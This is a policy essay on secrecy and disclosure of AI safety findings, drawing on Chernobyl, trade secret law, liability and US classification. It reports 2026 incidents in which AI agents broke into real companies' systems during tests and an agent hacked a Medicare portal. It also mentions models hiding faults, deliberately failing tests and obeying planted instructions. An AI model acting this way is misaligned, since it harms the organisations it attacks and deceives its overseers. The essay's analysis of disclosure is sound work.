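Even people who reject the accountability argument may have reason to value openness, because outsiders find errors that insiders miss. Insiders are few, tend to share assumptions and may suffer for reporting bad news. Outsiders have fewer reasons to defend a design, and some can build a reputation by finding faults in it.

Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) developed the practical case for openness in his essay *The Weapon of Openness*, a phrase he took from the physicist Niels Bohr. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that this access also helps adversaries, and used "weapon" to mean the net gain to a society's survival. Kantrowitz argued that secrecy does more harm than good in the long run, so open societies develop better technology than secretive ones.

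*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Kantrowitz's essay is presented as a narrow attack on secrecy in technology but uses arguments that seem to apply far more widely. The same reasoning might imply that companies should give their trade secrets to rivals, and few companies act as though they believe this.

The timescale of Kantrowitz's argument is also a weakness. An adversary can use a published detail at once, while the benefits of open criticism may take years to accumulate. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom was less confident about the long run, judging the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial but the later ones complex. Better technology is also not necessarily safer. If openness helped several companies build more capable models sooner, that would support Kantrowitz's argument about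 technology but might increase the risk of catastrophe.

His definition of openness is more useful for governing AI than his prediction, because the public can decide how to regulate a developer without seeing model weights or working jailbreaks.

### The flaw in Chernobyl's control rods

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is a well-documented case of insiders knowing about a dangerous flaw that most outsiders did not. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, reconstructs the case using two later Soviet investigations. It revises a 1986 report in which the agency's expert advisers had relied heavily on what Soviet officials told them.

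The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design. Its operators controlled the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, and pushing the rods in should have slowed the reaction. But most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing section. When a rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water sat beneath the graphite in the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed that water aside, the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the reactor's power. Full insertion took 18 seconds, which was too slow to make up for this.

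The designers of Chernobyl's RBMK reactor had been warned about its weaknesses long before the 1986 accident. In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a later Soviet commission traced the accident to the reactor's design and found that nobody had told the people in charge of operating RBMK plants the real causes. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the design, wanted a faster emergency shutdown system, but the plants did not get one until after Chernobyl.

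Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and said he would change the design, but he did not. He also recommended limiting how many rods operators could withdraw fully, but the plants never adopted the limit. According to INSAG-7, many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

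Chernobyl's operators had a rule about the minimum amount of control-rod capacity to keep in the core. They thought it was meant to help them keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that breaking it could make the reactor unstable and the shutdown system dangerous. The equipment that calculated this capacity was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a reading.

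On 26 April the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen far below the level in the test plan, and they had withdrawn almost all the rods. The shutdown rods then began moving down into the reactor, and a surge of power destroyed it. INSAG-7 concludes that the rods were probably a decisive factor, but that nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

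That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an improbable combination of violations by the operators. They admitted to some design weaknesses (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*) but did not reveal the problem with the rods. Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute told a news conference that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee the operators' "awkward and silly acts" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

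Foreign analysts then used the Vienna data to model the accident. Some could not easily reproduce the power surge, so they looked for another mechanism and publicly proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. This is good evidence that outsiders can find what insiders have hidden, even from incomplete data, but these outsiders already knew that a reactor had exploded. INSAG-7 judges that independent review would surely have exposed the design's defects before the accident. That is plausible, since Soviet engineers had found several of them, but no such review took place.

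Secrecy explains only part of the disaster. The chief designer did warn the plants about the rods, so failing to act on the warning mattered as much as failing to explain it to the operators. The regulator was too weak to insist on repairs, and until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The designers had apparently never calculated how bad the consequences could be, so even full disclosure might have understated the danger. INSAG-7 still criticises the operators for changing the test plan on the spot.

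Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, rejected much of that criticism. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that a reactor should be forbidden to operate if it could explode under conditions its operators could not avoid, and that explaining the danger to them was not the solution. Legasov later blamed the Soviet economic system and neglect by scientific managers and designers, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers.

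The speed of the repairs supports Dyatlov's point. Within about six weeks of the accident, officials announced the main technical improvements, including extra absorbers and a limit on how far operators could withdraw the rods. Engineers had known broadly what to do, but nobody had made them do it. An AI regulator that receives a confidential warning but cannot order a fix could end up in the same position. However, one accident cannot show how often secrecy leads to disaster, and AI companies face competitors, courts and journalists in a way that Soviet ministries did not.

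### Building highly capable AI in secret

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, argues that AI development could confine knowledge to even fewer people. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before they were publicly announced. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

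Only a few dozen people would then be assessing whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of the assessors' concerns to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo thinks such a group could easily approve a misaligned system, especially one that hid its faults. If the system turned out to be safe, the same few people would control an unprecedented source of power.

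Kokotajlo used to believe openness would make the race to AGI more dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard anyway and China's government would find out through spying. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes that developers publish their internal models' scores once those models have passed agreed benchmarks. They would also publish a safety case, a reasoned explanation of why their work does not endanger the public, and leave employees free to criticise it. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to any model still in internal use. The proposal does not include publishing model weights. Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into examining the safety case and the models.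 That is a guess, and the number of errors found would not rise in proportion to the number of reviewers, but a few dozen people would be a very small group to rely on.

One reader of the post objected that publicity would not prevent a concentration of power, because the government could take over the project and there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of everyone affected. This objection weakens Kokotajlo's argument about power but not his argument about finding errors.

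Another reader worried that the disclosures would help rival American companies and open-source developers by pointing them towards the right research. A defender of the proposal replied that the important question was how a rule binding every company would change the whole race, including whether a closer race would reduce spending on safety. The reader was partly persuaded, but still worried that information might flow from careful companies to reckless ones. The reader also agreed that monitoring for misuse could work well, especially if people checked about one in a thousand transcripts with help from AI.

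Published scores probably help rivals less than direct access to a model does. A government could therefore require developers to publish scores and safety cases while allowing only researchers it had vetted to access the models directly. This would lose some of the extra scrutiny that Kokotajlo wants but reduce the two risks that most worried his critics.

A further objection was that AGI might not be much of a secret, since outsiders can guess which problems developers will solve next. Another commenter thought that investors and people in the industry would probably know what was happening, but that without a credible source, everyone else could dismiss it as hype. Mandatory reports would provide such a source. Kokotajlo accepts that companies would not choose these measures by default.

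## Why companies keep risk findings to themselves

Economic theory gives some reason to think that companies would publish safety findings even if no law required it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that a seller who can prove how good a product is will usually do so, because buyers take silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling.

### Why silence does not unravel

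Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score, and customers and investors value a developer by the score they think it has. If every developer stayed silent, customers and investors would assume each one scored 50, the average. Any developer scoring above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those developers had published, customers and investors would assume the rest averaged 25, so every developer above 25 would publish too. This would continue until every developer had published except any that scored 0, which would have nothing to gain.

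The argument fails if the act of publishing itself harms a developer. Suppose the harm is equivalent to a loss of 10 points, and let t be the score at which a developer would be equally well off publishing or staying silent. For that developer, publishing is worth t − 10, and silence is worth the average score of the silent developers, which is t/2. These are equal when t is 20, so developers scoring below 20 stay silent.

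The argument also fails if outsiders are unsure whether a developer has any evidence, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but outsiders think there is only an even chance that a given developer has run the test. Some silent developers then have nothing to report, and these average 50. The others are hiding a score below t, and these average t/2. A developer is equally well off either way when its own score matches the average of everyone who is silent:

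t = (50 + (t/100) × (t/2)) / (1 + t/100)

In the solution, outsiders assume that a silent developer scored about 41, so a developer that scored 5 looks better if it says nothing. About 29 per cent of silent developers are hiding a score, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

Developers can hide bad results more easily when outsiders don't know who has tested. If outsiders were 90 per cent sure that each developer had evidence, only developers with scores below about 24 would withhold them. A law that required developers to run tests, or to list those they had run, would make silence more revealing even if the scores stayed private. At the moment outsiders often have to guess whether a developer has tested, as with the 813 Chinese models for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure.

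The theory also assumes that the audience cares about the score. Someone choosing a coding assistant may not care how the model did on a bioweapons test, and most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not the developer's customers. A developer might therefore lose little business by withholding the score.

Companies' reports to investors are consistent with these doubts. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings, the forms on which companies listed in the United States announce important events. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text to classify, a language model rated 67 per cent positive in tone and 18 per cent negative. The filings rarely mentioned safety risks. Companies may have had more good news than bad, so this does not prove that they were hiding bad news. But the filings gave investors little information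 about risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, did not have to file them.

Some drawbacks of disclosure are easy to reduce. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer that reveals which family an internal model belongs to might tip off rivals about a new training run long before release. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. Damage to a developer's reputation is harder to reduce. A developer that admits its models work for long periods without human supervision may attract regulators' attention, and Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing only a summary cannot remove that risk. They reply that developers benefit from finding such problems early, but a developer could get that benefit without telling anyone what it found.

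### Trade secret law

A company that prefers to stay silent often has a legal basis for doing so. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that almost any information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

- It is actually secret. The public does not already know it, and the company protects it, for example with security measures and confidentiality agreements.
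- It is commercially valuable because it is secret, so the company would lose some of that value if a competitor obtained it.

Training data, research ideas, knowledge of what does not work and methods of testing for danger can all meet both conditions. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a highly efficient test which any rival could copy once it knew the basic idea. Any useful description of the test would reveal that idea, so the developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure. The fact that a developer has reached a particular capability may be what a regulator most needs to know, but it can also qualify if the company keeps it quiet and announcing it would weaken the company's lead.

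Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A company that spends heavily on a better test loses its advantage if competitors can copy it for free, and it may then spend less on the next one. Hattingh accepts that there are strong reasons to protect AI companies' secrets and is not surprised that lawmakers exempt those secrets from disclosure.

He objects to how far the exemptions go. In September 2025 he reviewed transparency bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois that would make developers publish their safety protocols. All four let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, even if the result was incomprehensible. The developer had to describe and justify each redaction only as far as it could without revealing the secret. Officials in New York, Michigan and Illinois could ask for the full text, but the bills did not say what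 they could do with it. The California and New York bills have since become law.

The Illinois and Michigan bills also required a yearly audit by an outside firm. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to contest a questionable claim. Often only a court can settle whether something is a trade secret, so a company can treat it as one until someone sues.

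### The tobacco and pesticide cases

Lawmakers who want to narrow these exemptions later may face a constitutional obstacle. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the US government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and publishing a secret destroys its value. Whether publication counts as a taking depends largely on whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the government would keep the information secret.

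The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency had promised not to publish some of it. Congress then passed a law allowing disclosure. The court held that publishing the data Monsanto had submitted under the promise would be a taking, but that publishing data submitted after the law changed would not, because by then the company knew the agency might release it.

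A federal appeals court went further in 2002, when it invalidated a Massachusetts law that Philip Morris had challenged. The law let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce risks to public health. According to Hattingh, the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy, even though nobody had promised it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

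Hattingh fears that AI companies will be able to make the same argument. If the first AI laws let developers redact any trade secret, however important it is for safety, a developer could later tell a court that it had invested expecting this to continue. A legislature that wanted stricter rules in 2030 might then have to pay compensation or see a court strike down its law.

The *Monsanto* decision suggests that the danger is limited. A new law can end the expectation of confidentiality for information that a company produces afterwards, and safety results go out of date quickly. Losing the right to publish tests of today's models might matter little to a legislature by 2030. The Philip Morris ruling is more worrying because the expectation came from a long tradition, which could cover future products as well as past ones. Hattingh also notes ways around the problem. For example, a state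 can make disclosure a condition of receiving a benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits, so that companies choose to disclose.

The more important of his two proposed changes would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's plans for managing them. The developer could still withhold the passage on security grounds, and the law could state that model weights are always exempt from disclosure. Some laws already limit secrecy this way. California, for instance, denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data.

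The other change is a procedure for challenging redactions. The developer would send its redactions to the state attorney general with its reasons. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could argue its case or suggest another way to give the public the same information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials challenge companies this way. An attorney general would need technical staff to do this well, because judging whether a test description is uninformative requires knowing what a good one includes.

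### How other industries handled bad news

Companies in other industries have done more than keep existing findings to themselves. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort harmful practices into four types:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research people do and how they do it.
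- **Information visibility:** controlling which findings reach colleagues and outsiders.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how far people trust the evidence and what they take it to mean.
- **Acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting any recognition that the risk exists.

Tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). Researchers have used an archive of internal industry documents to trace how chemical and fossil fuel companies copied the tobacco industry's methods, as E&E News reported in *Paper tells how industries ‘shape the narrative’ on health threats*. The archive began with papers that lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests had forced into the open.

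No comparable archive exists for AI, so the evidence that developers do the same is weaker. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protections for outside researchers. A company that can close a researcher's account can influence what the researcher studies, whether or not it means to. A company's motives are just as unclear when it attacks a study's credibility. Anthropic's objection that GAO had set no baseline for its chatbot tests made the results look less alarming, but it was also a fair criticism.

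Ezell and Bucknall propose seven kinds of remedy: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity rules, risk assessments by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges, and compulsory experiments. Some of these could conflict. For example, a wider privilege might let a company investigate a fault without giving the results to people suing it, which would encourage investigation but keep more of the findings secret.

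Withholding findings can also weaken the case for a law requiring their disclosure. In 2024 several members of Congress from California opposed a state AI bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting for evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. This argument is persuasive for laws that only require companies to disclose what they know, but weaker for laws that restrict what companies may build, because missing evidence does not show that a danger is real.

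### Liability and the incentive not to look

A safety finding can become evidence against the company that made it. To win a negligence claim in the United States, an injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. An internal test that revealed the danger makes this easier to show, and people who sue can usually demand internal documents. Some lawyers advise companies to train engineers to avoid careless wording in emails about possible faults, because people who sue could later use it as evidence that the company knew about them.

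A company that skips a test may still be liable, since a court may decide that a careful company would have run it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting how a developer manages risk can both make its models safer and reduce its costs. That seems most likely when the records show that the developer acted on what it found. A developer that found a serious fault and released the model anyway would be better off in court without the record.

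Reporting laws can create a similar incentive. SB 53's quarterly summaries, for example, cover only the assessments of internal use that a developer chooses to carry out. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. LawAI recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they do not benefit from deliberately failing to notice them.

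Searching thoroughly for problems is expensive and can be embarrassing. In 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the company had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents. A developer that had not searched would have had fewer incidents to report and might have looked safer.

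Non-disclosure agreements stop people who know about a finding from sharing it. Companies have a legitimate reason to use them, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes care to protect it. But an agreement broad enough to cover a training method can easily cover a safety problem too, and the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak programmes cover safety problems by design. Ezell and Bucknall propose to address this by limiting confidentiality and protecting people who report risks.

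### How long disclosure took in 2026

Several AI models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 while their developers were testing or training them. The dates show how long each developer took to tell anyone.

Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran tests for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which models were supposed to attack imaginary targets. In May it asked Google's Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Someone had left internet access on by mistake, and Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In two other runs it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test,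 Says Report*.

Anthropic's models also breached three organisations, in tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) noted that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop after identifying the companies as real. Meta said its own model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced cyberattack. Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July.

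In the Australian case, which did not involve Irregular, OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

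A dash means that the table's sources, which are news coverage and company statements, give no date or explanation. Medicare portal dates are in Australian time. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Authorities told | Public learned | Who prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
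| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By late July | – | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident |
| Google's Gemini test breaches | May | End of July | Google says it told them, but gave no date | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Meta's test breach | – | By late July | – | By 18 September | – |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
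| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | – | 16 July | Hugging Face |

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth breach, in September, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety.

### What the delays reveal about motive

The Medicare breach stayed out of public view for 97 days, but for up to 54 of those days OpenAI apparently did not know about it. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) that the company found the breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. The late discovery suggests that OpenAI was monitoring its agents poorly in June, not that it was hiding the breach then.

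OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This would explain why OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Kwon had an obvious interest in describing the delay as a mistake, but OpenAI probably wasn't determined to hide the breach, since he agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email.

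OpenAI later alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring during training, which the company had added since June. OpenAI could evidently report a breach within days of learning about it. That makes its earlier four weeks of fact-finding harder to justify, though the company was under much more pressure to report quickly by the time it alerted New South Wales.

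The government was largely responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. Its officials needed some of that time to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, but they were also concerned about publicity. On 18 September the health insurance agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". The prime minister's office heard about the breach only the next day. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and other outlets broke the story on 24 September, reporting an announcement by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who criticised OpenAI for taking too long to inform the government.

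Google's delay is stronger evidence of a choice to stay silent. The company had known about the Gemini breaches for about seven weeks and disclosed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It said that the public did not need to know because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped by itself, and it did not claim to be still investigating. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to look for flaws and report them, although nobody had invited Gemini to do so.

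Google did tell the three companies, so the people who needed to change their passwords could do so. Its explanation still fits poorly with the theory of unravelling, because if Google really thought the episode showed its model behaving well, it had good news to publish. It may have expected readers to take the news badly, or thought the incident too minor to announce. Either is more likely than a plan to deceive the authorities, whom it says it informed.

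Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, within days of Irregular's warning to developers, which suggests that Google could have published much sooner. But OpenAI had just disclosed a similar incident, and Anthropic may have expected its own to come out, so its speed does not show that it is generally more candid. Meta's case shows very little without the date of its breach.

The table also leaves out every incident that nobody has disclosed, and those may include the longest delays. One incident that nearly stayed hidden came to light on 4 September, when outside researchers reported that AI agents had rebuilt deleted pages on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, using the site's edit history, and had written about 17,000 posts there. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own and admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's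 *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

Internal messages would be much better evidence of motive than dates. Australia's government released its own messages after a senator asked for them, so anyone can read what worried its officials. Those messages do not show what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another between 12 August and 10 September.

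## How safety information becomes a government secret

Australian officials released their messages about the Medicare breach because a senator asked for them. In the United States, officials have four main ways to keep safety information secret. They can classify it, treat it as nuclear information that the law makes secret automatically, claim an exemption from freedom of information law, or decline to publish it.

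### Classification by an official

An executive order, rather than an act of Congress, sets the rules for most classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an authorised official can classify information if it meets three conditions:

- The government owns it, produced it or controls it.
- It belongs to a listed category, such as intelligence methods or the weaknesses of systems that national security depends on.
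- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause.

A document is classified as Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Readers need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see that particular document. Anyone who quotes or summarises classified material has to mark the new document to match, so classifying one test can lead to the classification of every memo that discusses the results.

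If a developer tests its own model with its own questions, the ownership condition generally prevents the government from classifying the result just because it is alarming. But an agency that runs the test can classify what it finds. A developer that relies on government testers may therefore learn something about its own model that it is not allowed to publish.

The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide a crime or a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether something needs to be classified, they are supposed to leave it unclassified. Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials follow these rules, because they would have to read the classified documents to find out.

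### Nuclear information that starts out secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "Restricted Data", which the 1954 act kept but redefined. The category covers information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding to classify it, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. The government reads the act as applying even to a private person who works the information out from public sources.

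Courts have barely tested that reading. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the article's author had no security clearance. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A language model could combine public facts in the same way, for many people at once. The developer might not notice, because most of its staff cannot see the secret information they would need for comparison.

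The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on this problem since 2024. Its experts tested Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, written so that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which the two organisations tested on invented conversations so that the agency did not have to read customers' chats. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had been right 96 per cent of the time in early tests and was already screening conversations with Claude.

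NNSA gave Anthropic enough information to build a safeguard, apparently without revealing weapons secrets. This is a strong argument for involving security agencies in testing, because Anthropic could not have obtained this knowledge by being more open about its own work. However, outsiders cannot check the 96 per cent figure without the list and the test conversations, and the classifier may do worse on real conversations than on invented ones.

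### Exemptions from freedom of information law

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, though many requests take much longer. It has to release whatever it can, even if that means blacking out parts of a page, and it must justify anything it withholds under one of nine exemptions. Four of them are especially relevant to AI:

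- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute makes secret, including Restricted Data.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government has obtained from a company or another outsider.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged internal papers, such as early drafts and lawyers' advice.

Exemption 4 lets the government withhold trade secrets that a developer has given it. An agency could refuse to release a safety finding on commercial grounds even if publishing it would not help an attacker.

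A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court the agency has to justify its refusal, usually by producing a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record and names the exemption claimed for it. Judges are supposed to decide afresh whether the agency can withhold the records, and they can read them in private, but they tend to defer to officials' predictions about national security.

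Sometimes an agency will not even say whether it has records. In *Pickering v. CIA* (2026), the CIA had told a requester's lawyer that it could "neither confirm nor deny" having records that would reveal a classified association with the requester. If an agency gave that answer about a test of an AI model, outsiders would not know whether the test had happened, which would make it nearly a deep secret.

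### Declining to publish

Officials can also keep a document from the public without classifying it or citing an exemption. American agencies have to publish binding rules and general statements of policy, but most of their other documents stay unpublished until someone requests them. Calling a set of rules voluntary makes it easier to keep them unpublished. When asked in August 2026 about the new framework for reviewing AI models, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

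Delay can have the same effect. In March 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director proposed its first FOIA rules, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), and promised "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public". That August the office told the non-profit Protect Democracy that it would need more than 20 days to answer a request about the framework, "due to limited resources". The office was small and still writing its procedures, so it may well have been short of staff. But records are much less useful if they arrive after Congress has voted or a model has been released.

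### Why agencies withhold too much

The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, argued that officials gain power by knowing things others do not. He called the official secret an invention of bureaucracy, and thought officials defended it far beyond where it was needed. A parliament that cannot get the facts for itself has to depend on the officials it is supposed to supervise. Weber's argument also suggests that agencies will use secrecy against rival agencies.

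The reported dispute over CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, fits this theory. According to Hindustan Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Some of his colleagues resented his growing influence and thought the president had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. But Cairncross would have given the same instruction if he believed the reports were dangerous, so the dispute does not establish his motive.

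In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent the public cannot know. It attributed excessive secrecy to officials' incentives, which can produce it even if nobody is seeking power. Officials may be blamed for releasing something harmful, but they will probably never hear again about a harmless document they classified. The harm falls on the people who needed the document, who may not know it exists. A cautious official therefore has good reason to classify when in doubt, regardless of the rules.

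The commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of releasing information. It also argued that governments would protect their most important secrets better if they kept fewer secrets overall, because people lose respect for secrecy labels that are used too widely.

Both problems are probably worse for AI. Few officials have the experience to judge which details of a model test would help an attacker, so they will often be in doubt about what to classify. Classification also lasts too long for a field in which developers replace their best models within months. Under Executive Order 13526, it normally lasts ten years unless the official chooses another date, and it can last 25 or more. By the time a test result became public, it would have little practical use.

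### What secrecy can protect

Secrecy about AI testing is not always excessive. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a government with early access can repair its own systems before attackers get a similar tool. Semafor partly defended the White House on these grounds, suggesting that the real use of its framework was to give the government a head start. The head start might help with attack as well as defence, which would give officials another reason to keep the findings private. It does not benefit everyone, since people in other countries may be the targets.

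Tests also work better when their questions are secret. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on them, as with AISI's simulated network. A developer might also train a model to fail so that it escaped a restriction. Publishing questions based on real weaknesses in government networks would also be dangerous.

It is harder to judge whether the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous should be secret. If developers knew it, they could adjust a model until it scored slightly below. But a developer that doesn't know roughly what the score is cannot plan for a review, and may be unable to tell whether officials hold its competitors to the same standard.

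Secret testing creates its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that federal systems could become a target if they held sensitive details about models and cyber threats. Those details could include flaws like the ones Mythos reportedly found in the government's own networks. Keeping the results from the public would not help much if a foreign intelligence service could steal them.

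### How the US testing programme stopped publishing

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so the centre could publish reports only as long as officials allowed it.

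Some of the reports were useful to people choosing a model. In September 2025, CAISI reported that software agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. That result suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI, but businesses could also act on it.

The centre began to lose its public role in spring 2026. In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test their models before release. CNA reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May. People familiar with the matter told *The Wall Street Journal*, cited by Hindustan Times, that the White House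 had ordered its removal while officials finished an executive order.

President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process.** This would measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models met it.
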